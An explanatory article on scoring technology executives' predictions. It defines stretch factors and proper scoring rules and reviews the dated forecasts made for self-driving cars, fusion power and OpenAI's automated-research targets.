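# How Reliable Are Technology Executives' Predictions of What Their Technology Will Do?

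## What is an executive's capability prediction, and how can it be scored?

A capability prediction is a public statement that a technology will be able to do a specific thing by a stated or implied date. Technology executives often make such predictions. For example, a carmaker's founder promises a car that drives without a person by next year. The head of a fusion start-up names the year in which its plant will produce more electricity than it consumes. The head of an AI company expects machines to write most software within months. Investors, officials and students choosing a degree act on these predictions, so it matters how often they come true.

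"Executive" here covers founders, chief executives and senior officers, such as a chief scientist, who speak for a company. Statements on a company's website also count. Some famous early predictions about AI fall outside this definition because they came from researchers who ran no company. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) traces AI forecasting back to a poll of attendees at the Dartmouth conference, the 1950s meeting that launched the field. It also describes a successful forecast from a 1995 textbook by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. They plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the best human player in 1997.

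### Capability, release, adoption and target

Suppose the head of a robot company says, "Our robots will be delivering parcels in Chicago next year." She could mean that a robot will manage a delivery in a test, which is a claim about capability, or that customers will be able to order the service, which is a claim about release. A listener might think she means adoption, with robots carrying a large share of the city's parcels. Or next year might only be the company's target. A manager can set a target she expects to miss, because a tight deadline keeps people working quickly.

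The date a system works and the date it goes on sale can be years apart, because a company may hold back a system that works or sell one that works badly. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, a guide to writing forecasting questions, gives the example "Will Waymo expand to London?", about the robotaxi company. "Expand" could mean issuing a press release, getting a testing permit or carrying a paying passenger, which happen months apart.

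Specialists disagree about whether forecasters should focus on a technology's capabilities or its impact. When Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked experts to rate research questions by importance, ratings for "capabilities or impact?" varied about as much as those for any other question on the list. In practice, a scorer should judge executives on whichever one they predicted, and should not count a demonstration when the prediction was of a service.

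Legal language doesn't help separate targets from predictions. The standard prospectus wording in the law firm Cooley's *Special Note Regarding Forward-Looking Statements* gives management's plans and objectives the same label as its expectations about future results.

### What "will", "may", "we aim to" and "on track" claim

Small changes of verb alter what would prove a statement wrong. The examples below are invented.

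| Statement | What the speaker claims | What would show it to be false |
|---|---|---|
| "Our truck will drive itself from Dallas to Houston by December." | The drive will happen by then | No such drive by 31 December |
| "Our truck may drive itself from Dallas to Houston by December." | The chance is above zero | Practically nothing |
| "We aim to have our truck drive itself to Houston by December." | The company is working toward that date | Evidence that it had no such aim |
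| "We're on track for a driverless run to Houston in December." | Work so far matches a schedule ending in December | Evidence that the schedule had already slipped |

Only the first row is a plain capability prediction. The last is slippery, since outsiders rarely get to see the schedule.

*Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making* summarizes research by Teigen and Filkuková, which suggests that many people use even "will" for what they expect rather than for what they think is certain. When outcomes vary, people also tend to use "will" for the low end of the range and "can" for the high end. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022), a review, gives the example of batteries with varying lives, where people say that a battery "will" last 1.5 hours and "can" last 3.5. So an executive who says "our car can go 500 miles without help" may well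 be describing the best run so far, while a buyer takes it to mean the usual one.

Predictions that use "may", "might" or "could" are much harder to score. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has run large forecasting tournaments, in which people put probabilities on future events and organizers score the results. Tetlock (2015) says in *Edge Master Class 2015* that people take "could" or "might" to mean anything from about a 10% chance to about 85%. *How Much Better Can We Get When We Get Serious* (Tetlock, 2016) gives somewhat different but still wide ranges, 9% to 64% for "might happen" and 2% to 56% for "could happen". However, *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites a synthesis of 20 studies covering 52 expressions, in which people broadly agreed on what most of them meant, with the notable exception of "possible".

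Wording can also affect people's recommendations without changing the probability they infer. In an experiment that Teigen describes, people advised a migraine patient about a new treatment. Nearly everyone recommended it after reading that there was "some possibility" it would help, but only a third did after reading that this was "quite uncertain", although people took both phrases to mean a chance of roughly 30 to 35%. An executive and a sceptical analyst could therefore sound as if they disagreed even when they assigned the same probability to an outcome.

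An executive's prediction may also reach readers secondhand, through reporting. In October 2025 OpenAI announced target dates for automating its own research. In a post reproduced in timkellogg.me's *Bluesky Thread* (2025), its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had "set internal goals of having" an automated research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He added, "We may totally fail at this goal." According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, he had called both dates "plausible" on a livestream the day before.

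That is a target with a prominent disclaimer, but press coverage soon made it sound firmer. Storyboard18's *OpenAI aims to build a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028* (2025) kept "aims" in the headline but used "on track" in the text. Rebecca Bellan's TechCrunch article, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028* (2025), used "will have" in the headline. The Information reported the same dates from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and called them a "very specific prediction". The journalists had some basis for stronger wording, since by The Information's account Pachocki spoke of what OpenAI expected, which is more than an aim. Still, scoring has to start from the executive's original wording, because the verb in a headline may be the journalist's.

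### Resolution criteria

Resolution criteria are the conditions, fixed in advance, under which a prediction counts as having come true. *Question writing and submission guidelines*, from the forecasting platform Metaculus, asks question writers to define every term, name the source that will settle the question, consider edge cases, and say what happens if the source disappears. It also borrows a test from Tetlock, which asks whether a clairvoyant looking at the future could say definitively whether the event happened. "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" does not clearly pass, because there is no settled way to tell one sort of AI goal from another. Metaculus suggests replacing such a question with several narrow ones.

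Most executives' statements would be too vague to score. In 2007 Steve Ballmer, then chief executive of Microsoft, said the iPhone had no chance of getting "any significant market share", a prediction that appears on lists of the worst ever made about technology. Shortform's *The Challenge of Measuring Forecast Accuracy* points out that the claim depends on which market he meant. The iPhone's share was 42% of smartphones in the United States, which would make Ballmer badly wrong, but 6% of all mobile phones worldwide, which would make his prediction defensible.

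Even careful people make predictions that are hard to score. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether restaurants would regularly sell a dish of cultured meat for under $100. By late 2021 the parties couldn't tell who had won, because "regularly", "sell" and "restaurant" were all unclear, and an arbiter had to settle it. The bet at least had written terms, which a remark in an interview lacks.

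OpenAI published its definition of a research intern only when it announced that it had built one. *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September 2026, said that OpenAI had reached the goal by the company's own measurements. It defined the intern as a system that handles "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled person a few days. Altman's October 2025 post had contained no such definition. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that the company had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade.

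The objection is about procedure and doesn't show that the grade is wrong. Human interns need supervision too, as Gear Live concedes. But the grade depends heavily on the definition chosen. OpenAI also reported that over half of its agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention. A judge could count the prediction as correct if the criteria written in 2025 had said "under supervision", but would have trouble doing so if they had said "without intervention".

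### Measuring lateness

The horizon of a prediction is the time between the day someone makes it and the predicted date. The stretch factor is the time the event actually took to arrive divided by the horizon. If a company promises a service in 12 months and it arrives after 30, the factor is 30 / 12 = 2.5. A factor of 1 means the event arrived on time, and a factor below 1 means it arrived early. If "by September" meant by the end of that month and one accepts OpenAI's definition, the research intern arrived in a little over 10 months against a horizon of about 11, so its factor is roughly 0.9.

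The same delay produces a larger stretch factor when the promised time was shorter. A service that arrives three months late has a factor of 4 if the promise was for one month and 1.025 if it was for ten years. Comparisons of stretch factors therefore work best among predictions with similar horizons.

Many predicted events haven't happened, so these censored predictions have only a minimum factor. If the 12-month service still doesn't exist after 36 months, its factor is at least 3, and the minimum grows every month. Leaving out such cases makes predictions look more accurate than they were, because they are often the worst misses. In an invented example, three of five 12-month promises came true after 12, 18 and 24 months, and two remain unfulfilled after 60. The average factor is 1.5 for the three fulfilled promises, but at least 2.9 for all five when the other two are counted at their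 minimum of 5 each. The median is more useful here because it is exactly 2 however long the last two take.

A prediction whose date is still ahead is also censored, but it isn't late. In early December 2026, OpenAI's prediction of an automated researcher was about 13 months into a horizon of about 29 months, which gives it a minimum factor of 0.45. That figure doesn't indicate whether the company will meet the date.

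### Scoring probabilities

A prediction can be judged by how late the predicted event happens, or by how confident the speaker was and whether that confidence was justified. Judging confidence requires defining a few more terms.

A base rate is how often similar events have happened in the past, used as a starting probability. The past cases used to calculate it are the reference class. Suppose carmakers have promised a driverless service within a year 40 times and delivered 6 times, and the executive now making that promise has kept four of her own five promises about other products. The base rate is 15% if the reference class is the carmakers' promises and 80% if it is her own. Choosing between the two classes requires judgment, and much disagreement about executives is over this choice.

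Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a forecaster says "70%" on a hundred occasions and about 70 of the events happen, she is well calibrated. But a forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. In the carmaker example, someone who gave every promise a 15% chance would be perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts wouldn't distinguish the promises that would be kept from those that wouldn't.

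Scoring rules reward calibration and discrimination together. The Brier score, which dates from 1950, is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Someone who gives 80% to a launch scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it fails. Saying 50% earns 0.25 either way. (Some versions add up the gaps for both outcomes, which doubles every number.)

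The logarithmic score, from 1952, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower scores are again better. The same 80% forecast scores −ln 0.8 = 0.22 if the launch happens and −ln 0.2 = 1.61 if it doesn't. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains that the score is appealing because, for independent events, adding log scores amounts to multiplying the probabilities, so the total ranks forecasters by the probability they gave to the full set of outcomes.

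Both rules are strictly proper, in the terminology of *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025): a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating what she really believes. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. If she believes the probability is q and states p, her expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

which is lowest when p equals q.

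Some natural-looking rules lack this property. *Forecasting* (2020), an overview of the field, gives the example of the linear score, which is still in common use. A forecaster's score is the probability she put on the actual outcome. If she believes 70% and says so, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. She can raise it to 0.70 by exaggerating and claiming 100%.

The two proper rules differ most in how they treat overconfidence. A forecaster who says 99% and is wrong gets a Brier score of 0.98, close to the worst possible score of 1. Her log score is 4.6, and it would be infinite if she had said 100%. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) therefore suggests that the Brier score may suit settings where overconfidence is less dangerous.

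These scores are hard to apply to executives because executives rarely give a probability. Teigen describes a general pattern in which speakers prefer to use words and listeners prefer to get numbers. The scorer then has to guess the number. Suppose an executive announced that a product "will ship by December", and it didn't. A scorer who reads "will" as 95% gives her a Brier score of 0.90 and a log score of 3.00, while one who reads it as 70% gives her 0.49 and 1.20. The difference comes entirely from the scorer's interpretation. Official vocabularies don't solve this problem, because executives don't use them and the institutions that do define the words slightly differently: in Teigen's comparison, "likely" starts at 66% for the UN's climate panel and at 60% for NATO. Most executives' statements can therefore be scored only by cruder measures, namely whether the predicted event happened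 by the date and, if not, the stretch factor.

### What a statement is worth as evidence

A prediction without a number can still shift a listener's estimate. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a statement being made if the predicted event is coming, divided by the probability of it being made if the event is not. If executives would announce a launch date in 80% of cases where the launch is coming and 40% of cases where it isn't, the ratio is 2. A ratio of 1 would mean the announcement carries no information.

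The ratio depends heavily on what the speaker would lose if the statement proved false. Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker would lose nothing, and a confident aside on a podcast usually comes close. A "costly signal" is an action or statement that would be expensive for someone who didn't believe the prediction, such as signing a contract with a large penalty for late delivery. An executive could give the same delivery date on a podcast or in such a contract.

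Any tally of hits and misses also needs a fair sample of predictions, which is hard to get because only some predictions are made, reported or remembered. The resulting distortion is called a selection effect. For example, people still repeat Ballmer's remark about the iPhone largely because it sounds so wrong.

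## How did executives' predictions about self-driving cars turn out?

Most of the well-known predictions came true late or not at all. How late depends on whether the executive meant that driverless cars would work in some places or everywhere. In October 2020 Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona. As of December 2026, nobody can buy a car that drives itself on every road.

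SAE, a standards body, grades driving automation in levels. A Level 2 car steers, brakes and accelerates while its driver watches the road. A Level 4 car needs no driver within set limits, such as one city in good weather. A Level 5 car has no such limits, and no company claims to have one.

### The dates that companies named

In the table below, "somewhere" refers to Waymo's opening in October 2020. When a prediction names a year, its horizon runs to the end of that year. "At least" marks a prediction that had not come true by the last date counted, which is 5 December 2026 unless the outcome column gives an earlier date.

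| Speaker | Said | Claim | Date named | Outcome | Stretch factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, co-founder of Google | Sep 2012 | People could "count on one hand" the years until they experienced driverless cars | 2017 | Waymo opened near Phoenix in 2020 | 1.6 somewhere; at least 2.8 everywhere |
| Carlos Ghosn, chief executive of Nissan | Aug 2013 | Nissan would be ready to introduce "Autonomous Drive" | 2020 | Driver assistance on highways, but no driverless car | About 1 as highway assistance; at least 1.8 as a driverless car |
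| Dan Ammann, president of General Motors (GM) | Mar 2014 | He would be surprised if self-driving cars didn't arrive | 2020 | Waymo opened near Phoenix in 2020 | 1.0 somewhere; at least 1.9 everywhere |
| Chris Urmson, head of Google's project | Mar 2015 | His team was "committed" to his son not taking a driving test | Sep 2019 | Waymo opened near Phoenix in 2020 | 1.2 somewhere; at least 2.6 everywhere |
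| Wang Jing, senior vice president of Baidu | Jun 2016 | Baidu would mass-produce driverless cars | 2021 | Paid driverless rides in two Chinese cities from August 2022 | At least 1.2 |
| Mark Fields, chief executive of Ford | Aug 2016 | A "high-volume, fully autonomous" car in commercial ride-hailing | 2021 | Ford gave up in October 2022 | At least 1.9 |
| John Zimmer, president of Lyft | Sep 2016 | Autonomous cars would provide most Lyft rides | 2021 | People still drive most Lyft rides | At least 2.0 |
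| Dan Ammann, GM | Nov 2017 | Driverless cars in large numbers | 2019 | A small night service in 2022; GM closed it down in 2024 | About 2 for the small service; never in large numbers |

Brin, Urmson and, in 2014, Ammann made predictions about the technology in general, which were fairly accurate if read as saying that self-driving cars would be available somewhere. Companies' promises about their own products fared worse. Waymo's success makes Ammann's 2014 prediction correct on that reading, but it doesn't fulfill Ford's promise about its own cars.

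Even one executive's predictions on one day can be hard to score. Brin spoke at Google's headquarters, where California's governor was signing a law on driverless cars. According to the Mountain View Voice (2012), his "count on one hand" remark referred to when people would be able to "experience this". Consumer Watchdog's *Jerry Brown Signs Driverless Car Bill* applied the same phrase to the technology becoming "widely available". Brin also predicted at the event that driverless cars would be commercially available within a decade. Waymo beat that date, for a factor of 0.8. The factor for his remarks that afternoon therefore ranges from 0.8 to at least 2.8, depending on which prediction is used and how it is read.

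Ghosn's promise was exaggerated in the retelling. Nissan (2013) committed itself to a technology it called Autonomous Drive, and IEEE Spectrum's *Nissan Says* (2013) reported that driverless cars were seven years away. Nissan had partly invited this reading, since its press release offered people with disabilities the prospect of "true independence". But in a July 2014 speech, Ghosn said that the driver of an Autonomous Drive car stays at the wheel and in control, and that fully self-driving cars were a long way from commercial reality (*Carlos Ghosn outlines launch timetable for Autonomous Drive technologies*, 2014). He promised traffic-jam driving by the end of 2016, lane changes in 2018 and the ability to cross city crossroads before the end of the decade. Nissan's record was respectable for driver assistance. It sold a version of the traffic-jam feature in 2016 and of the lane-change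 feature in 2019, but missed the date for crossroads.

Ford announced an "intention" to put a Level 4 car into ride-hailing service in 2021, in a press release reproduced by Electrek (2016). Durbin (2016), in *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021*, reported that the car would have no steering wheel or pedals. In October 2022 Ford and Volkswagen shut down Argo AI, the start-up they were backing to build the system. Jim Farley, by then Ford's chief executive, said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2022) that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were "a long way off". Ford blamed the technology and its cost, not regulators. According to The Robot Report, Farley said the missing pieces were cheap and reliable sensors, software that could run on a car's limited computing power, and neural networks that drove more safely than people in busy cities.

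In 2014, Ammann predicted autonomous cars by 2020, and he was right with under three months to spare. He was talking about technical ability, not about when anyone could buy such a car, according to Business Standard's *General Motors president predicts autonomous cars by 2020* (2014). By November 2017 GM owned Cruise, a self-driving company, and he presumably knew far more, but his prediction that month did not come true. He told investors to expect driverless cars in large numbers in 2019, though WardsAuto also reported his warning that the timing would depend on safety. In July 2019 he postponed the launch and answered "As soon as possible" when asked for a new date, according to Associated Press' *GM's Cruise delays autonomous ride service beyond 2019* (2019).

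Cruise did run a driverless taxi service on a small scale. Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, took three of its taxis in San Francisco one evening in 2022 (Brooks 2023). The service then had about 32 cars and ran from around 10:30pm to 5am in good weather. GM suspended it in late 2023, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, and disbanded it in December 2024.

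Urmson's statements became more careful with time. At the TED conference in March 2015 he said that his 11-year-old son was due to take his driving test in four and a half years, and MyJoyOnline quotes him as saying that his team was "committed to making sure that doesn't happen", which is more a target than a forecast. A year later he gave a range of three to 30 years, and Fox Business' *Everything We Learned About Google's Self-Driving Car at SXSW* stressed that the three years applied only to some people. In 2019, after founding the self-driving company Aurora, he said in an interview relayed by Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really?* that he expected a few hundred or a few thousand vehicles within five years, and driverless cars everywhere in 30 to 50. Waymo had several hundred cars in three cities by 2024, so the nearer prediction came true.

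The bold predictions were also concentrated in 2016. A year earlier, Fortune (2015) reported that most car executives thought a commercial autonomous car was at least a decade away. Their forecasts were too late if they meant cars that could operate somewhere, but look much more accurate if they meant cars that could operate everywhere. Few people quote these forecasts.

### Elon Musk's annual dates

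Every year since 2013, Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, has given a date for full or nearly full self-driving. The table lists one prediction from each year. None of those due by the end of 2025 came true on time.

The factors are generous to Musk. For claims that the cars would be able to drive themselves, the end date is January 2026, when Tesla first gave paid rides without a safety monitor, in Austin, Texas, although Musk usually meant any Tesla on any road. The 2016, 2019, 2024 and 2025 claims remain unfulfilled, so the end date for their factors is December 2026.

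| Said | Claim | Date named | Minimum stretch factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sep 2013 | Cars drive 90% of miles themselves | 2016 | Too vague to score |
| Oct 2014 | Fall asleep in the car and wake up at the destination | 2023 | 1.2 |
| Dec 2015 | "Complete autonomy" | Dec 2017 | 5.0 |
| Oct 2016 | A drive from Los Angeles to New York without a touch | Dec 2017 | 8.4 |
| May 2017 | Sleep at the wheel | 2019 | 4.4 |
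| Nov 2018 | Full self-driving as a "generalized solution" | 2019 | 6.2 |
| Apr 2019 | Over a million robotaxis | 2020 | 4.5 |
| Jul 2020 | Basic functionality for Level 5 | Dec 2020 | 11.6 |
| Jan 2021 | More reliable than a human driver | Dec 2021 | 5.4 |
| Apr 2022 | Cameras and neural networks that match humans | Dec 2022 | 5.3 |
| Jul 2023 | Level 4 or 5 | Dec 2023 | 5.2 |
| Oct 2024 | Unsupervised driving in Texas and California | Dec 2025 | 1.8 |
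| Jul 2025 | Autonomous ride-hailing for half the US population | Dec 2025 | 3.1 |
| Jan 2026 | Fully autonomous cars in a quarter to half of the US | Dec 2026 | Not yet due |

His most accurate early prediction was the one that allowed the most time. In 2014 he said the technology would take nine years, which was off by about two years. By late 2015 he was predicting two years, and from 2020 he usually said it would arrive "this year".

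The coast-to-coast drive is the most specific of these claims. Musk said in October 2016 that a Tesla would go from a home in Los Angeles to Times Square by the end of 2017 "without the need for a single touch, including the charger". He called this a goal he felt "pretty good about". At TED in April 2017 he said it would happen in November or December. On an earnings call in February 2018, after the deadline had passed, he said it would take three months, or "six months at the outside". A reader commenting on CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk's Missed Full Self-Driving Targets Are Even Wilder Than I Remembered* says the trip seems to have happened about nine years after the original promise, with people doing the charging. On that timing, and if the charging requirement is ignored, the drive took about 7.5 times as long as Musk predicted in 2016 and about 15 times as long as the six months he gave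 in 2018.

At a Tesla investor event in April 2019, Musk predicted a million robotaxis "next year for sure", though he allowed that regulators wouldn't approve them everywhere. Tesla planned to send new software to cars that customers already owned, which would then earn money as taxis. This made the number more plausible, because Tesla didn't have to build a special fleet. But the software wasn't ready, and at the start of 2023 Brooks put the number of Tesla robotaxis at "still solidly zero". Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, with a safety monitor in the front passenger seat. On 4 December 2026 Texas had 1,958 Tesla robotaxis on its register, about 0.2% of a million. Owners still can't add their own cars to the fleet, though Tesla said in October 2026 that they would be able to in 2027.

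How confident Musk sounded was not much of a guide to whether he would be right. In February 2019 he said of that year's date, "That is not a question mark." In July 2023 he hedged, saying, "I've been wrong in the past, I may be wrong this time." He missed the dates he gave in both years. He did better with dates a few weeks away. In June 2025 he tentatively gave 22 June for the Austin launch and 28 June for the first car to drive itself from the factory to a customer, and Tesla met both dates.

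### Where driverless cars work in late 2026

Waymo said in October 2026 that it was completing more than 500,000 paid rides a week, and the chief executive of its parent company said it operated in 15 major US cities. Tesla runs cars with no one supervising from inside in eight metropolitan areas: Austin, Dallas, Fort Worth, Houston and San Antonio in Texas, and Miami, Orlando and Tampa in Florida. These areas range from 690 square miles in Austin to 24 around Tampa. Tesla's service in the San Francisco Bay Area still has a safety driver in every car. In his January 2026 prediction, Musk also mentioned "dozens of major cities" by the end of the year, and with less than a month to go, Tesla is well short of that.

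These services also depend on people outside the car. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, but they sometimes sent requests for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. The requests piled up and stationary cars blocked junctions. Brooks (2026) argues in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that a service like this falls somewhat short of Level 4. Most passengers would probably call it driverless. It fulfils an executive's promise of "no driver" but not a promise of "no human involvement".

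Waymo has met or exceeded its recent expansion targets. It promised two new cities for 2025 and opened both. It then promised five more for 2026, which would have brought its total to ten, and had reached 15 by October. Predicting how fast a working service will expand seems to be much easier than predicting when the technology will first work, although Waymo is only one company.

### The cautious insiders

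Some people in the industry were more cautious. Travis Kalanick, then chief executive of Uber, told an interviewer in 2016 that he had no answer for when driverless fleets would arrive. Gill Pratt, head of Toyota's research institute, said at the CES trade show in January 2017 that nobody in the industry was close to Level 5. He added that companies promising autonomous cars for the early 2020s probably meant Level 4. In November 2018 John Krafcik, then chief executive of Waymo, said that it would take decades for driverless cars to be everywhere and that they would always have some constraints.

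Competitive position doesn't explain the caution, since Krafcik was ahead, Kalanick was trying to catch up, and Toyota wasn't trying to be first. A technical job might help explain it. John Capp, a research director at GM, complained in WardsAuto's *Hold Your Horses, Self-Driving Production Cars Long Way Off* that demonstration cars like Google's had "created a lot of hype". But Urmson was as technical as anyone and still aimed for 2019, while Kalanick was cautious even though he wasn't an automotive engineer.

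Pratt, Krafcik and Kalanick all worded their predictions cautiously. Pratt and Krafcik separated a car that works within limits from one that works anywhere, and Kalanick declined to name a date. This deserves only partial credit, since a person who gives no date can't miss it. Krafcik's company, Waymo, also missed when it gave numbers. In March 2018 it announced that it would get up to 20,000 Jaguars in the first two years of production, enough for a million trips a day. By May 2025, according to Brooks, it had 1,500 cars and planned to finish about 2,000 more. Its half a million rides a week are about 7% of a million a day.

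### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

Brooks's predictions offer a comparison from outside the car industry, though he has founded several robot companies. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. Most took the form "no earlier than" a given year, and a few took the form "by" a given year.

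He also kept a chart of 20 predictions that major executives had made by 2017. At the start of 2026, the deadlines for 18 of them had passed, and by his count none had come true, even late. His standard is strict, because he doesn't accept a service with remote helpers as what the executives promised.

His own predictions were much more accurate. He said driverless taxis would not reach ten major US cities before 2025, and Waymo was in five at the end of 2025. He also said they would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest cities before 2028. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), he declared this second prediction correct 18 months early, even after relaxing his definition to allow remote operators. He is very likely right, because Waymo would have to expand from 15 cities to 50 in a little over a year to prove him wrong.

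His date for the most important step was too late. He had predicted that a driverless taxi able to pick up and drop off anywhere within part of a major city would not arrive before 2032. In his January 2025 update he conceded that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years early, but objected that it relied on remote staff and was more limited than a human driver in where it would stop. He also underrated Tesla, writing in January 2026 that its taxi with no steering wheel was "years away from any realistic deployment", but paying passengers were riding in one in Austin that September. He sometimes predicted changes too early. He expected a major city to reserve an area for driverless cars by 2031, and now thinks that date is in "grave danger".

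A "no earlier than" prediction is also easier to get right than the executives' "by" predictions. Brooks would be correct if he said "no earlier than 2028" and the event came in 2060, while an executive who said "by 2021" would be wrong if it came in 2022. Brooks's record is good evidence that the executives' dates were too early, but weaker evidence that he knew the right ones.

### Surveys of the industry

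All the statements so far come from people prominent enough to be quoted. The consulting firm McKinsey has surveyed a wider group of industry decision-makers three times about when they expect autonomous vehicles to be in wide use. *Autonomous vehicles moving forward* reports that the dates expected in the 2023 survey were two to three years later on average than those in the 2021 survey. *Where to next?* reports that the dates were another one to two years later in the January 2025 survey, which had 91 respondents.

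Over the first two years or so, the predicted dates moved back by 1 to 1.5 years for each year that passed. Over the next year and a half or so, they moved back by 0.7 to 1.3 years per year. The rate for the whole period was roughly 0.9 to 1.4 years per year.

If a date recedes by *s* years every year, the remaining wait shrinks by only 1 − *s* years annually. A horizon of *H* years then takes *H* / (1 − *s*) years to run out, for a stretch factor of

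$$\frac{1}{1-s}.$$

If a predicted date slips by half a year every year, the wait is twice as long as first predicted. If it slips by a full year every year, the event never arrives, and the industry's average prediction slipped at close to that rate. The rate is unlikely to stay constant, and the date for robotaxis seems to have slipped less than the average. In McKinsey's later article, respondents expect robotaxis at large scale in 2030 "rather than 2029", a slip of about 0.7 years per year. But the 2023 article had already given 2030, which would mean no slip at all. Neither article explains the discrepancy.

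The surveys show that the optimism went beyond a few famous executives. If the earlier answers had been unbiased, later rounds should have moved the predicted dates earlier about as often as later, but both rounds moved them later. Two revisions aren't many, though, and a single shock, such as investors losing interest in 2022, could have delayed every kind of vehicle at once. The averages may also have moved partly because different people answered.

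The surveys also don't separate what the technology can do from when it will be adopted. About 60% of respondents in 2023 called regulation the biggest bottleneck, and high costs ranked as the main difficulty in the latest round. A respondent could therefore move her date back by two years without becoming less confident in the technology itself.

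## How did company predictions about fusion power turn out?

As of December 2026, no company has generated net electricity from fusion, and companies have missed every date in the record below that has passed. Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as the sun does. The fuel has to reach about 100 million °C. At that temperature it is a plasma, meaning its electrons have separated from their nuclei. A reactor must keep the plasma hot and stable without letting it touch anything solid.

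### Four milestones

A new fusion machine reaches first plasma when it first makes a plasma, which tests the equipment and needn't involve any fusion. It reaches scientific break-even when the fuel releases more energy than the heating put into it. A plant makes net electricity when it generates more than the whole site uses, and it is commercial only when it sells power to a grid. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility, a US government laser laboratory, got more energy out of its fuel than its lasers delivered, and Mechanical Engineering's *Fusion Time* reports seven repeats since. The lasers delivered about 2 megajoules (MJ) and the fuel released about 3 MJ, but the equipment drew roughly 300 MJ from the grid. The claim "more energy out than in" was therefore true for scientific break-even but not for net electricity, because the facility as a whole used about 100 times more energy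 than it produced.

The milestones don't have to come in that order. Helion's *How to make fusion electricity without ignition* argues that a machine could make net electricity before scientific break-even if it recovered most of the energy it put in. In a simplified version of the argument, a share *h* of the electricity drawn ends up heating the plasma, the fuel releases *Q* times that heat, and the machine turns a share *r* of the total back into electricity. It makes net electricity only if

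$$h\,r\,(1+Q) > 1.$$

If *h* is 1 and *r* is 0.95, a *Q* of 0.06 is enough to produce net electricity. If *r* is 0.4, roughly the efficiency of a steam turbine, *Q* has to exceed 1.5. Helion, a start-up in Washington state, could therefore sensibly promise net electricity without promising break-even in the fuel, but its machine would have to lose very little energy.

### The company record

The table uses the same counting rules as the self-driving tables.

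| Company | Said | Claim | Date named | Outcome | Minimum stretch factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helion | 2014 | Break-even in three years | 2017 | Not reached | About 4 |
| Lockheed Martin | Oct 2014 | A prototype in five years | Oct 2019 | Lockheed cancelled the project | 2.4 |
| Lockheed Martin | Oct 2014 | Deployment in "as little as ten years" | Oct 2024 | Lockheed cancelled the project | 1.2 |
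| Helion | Oct 2015 | A commercial reactor within six years | Oct 2021 | First plant under construction | 1.9 |
| General Fusion | Oct 2015 | Producing energy in "about a decade" | Oct 2025 | Not reached | 1.1 |
| TAE | Jan 2019 | Commercialization in five years | Jan 2024 | First plant planned for 2031 | 1.6 |
| Commonwealth Fusion Systems | Jan 2020 | Scientific break-even | 2025 | Planned for 2027 | 1.2 |
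| First Light Fusion | Jan 2020 | Scientific break-even | 2024 | Not reached | 1.4 |
| Helion | Nov 2021 | Net electricity from its Polaris prototype | 2024 | Helion dropped the goal | 1.6 |
| Helion | May 2023 | Electricity from Polaris | 2024 | Not reached | 2.2 |
| Helion | May 2023 | A power plant online | 2028 | Not yet due | – |

Most of these factors are far below Elon Musk's for self-driving, but mainly because the fusion companies were predicting further ahead. General Fusion, for example, is over a year late but has a factor of only 1.1.

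Lockheed Martin, the US arms maker, postponed its target dates for fusion power before any of them came due. The American Nuclear Society's *Friday Nuclear Matinee* gives the company's early goals as a prototype by 2018 and a commercial system by 2023. Lockheed Martin (2014) then announced a prototype in five years and deployment in as little as ten, about a year later in each case. The company reasoned that a reactor 90% smaller than earlier designs would take under a year to design, build and test, so engineers could improve it through repeated trials. Norris's *Skunk Works Building Bigger Fusion Reactor* reports that the company still called its plans "on track" in 2019. Trimble's *Skunk Works Halted Nuclear Fusion Effort Before 2021* reports that it gave up before 2021 but that an executive confirmed this only after at least three years, so anyone scoring the prediction in the meantime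 would have thought the project was delayed when it had been cancelled.

TAE, a Californian company formerly called Tri Alpha Energy, began more cautiously. In 2015 its co-founder Michl Binderbauer said of people promising a reactor in five years, "I know it's impossible." He told Grossman (2015), in *Inside the Quest for Fusion, Clean Energy's Holy Grail*, that the "first commercial steps" could come within a decade. By January 2019 he was chief executive, and The NESS's *Fusion in Five Years?* (2019) quotes him promising commercialization in five years. The two predictions are compatible, since five years from 2019 falls within the decade he gave in 2015. But in December 2025, almost seven years after the second prediction, Fortune (2025) reported that TAE planned its first power plant for 2031.

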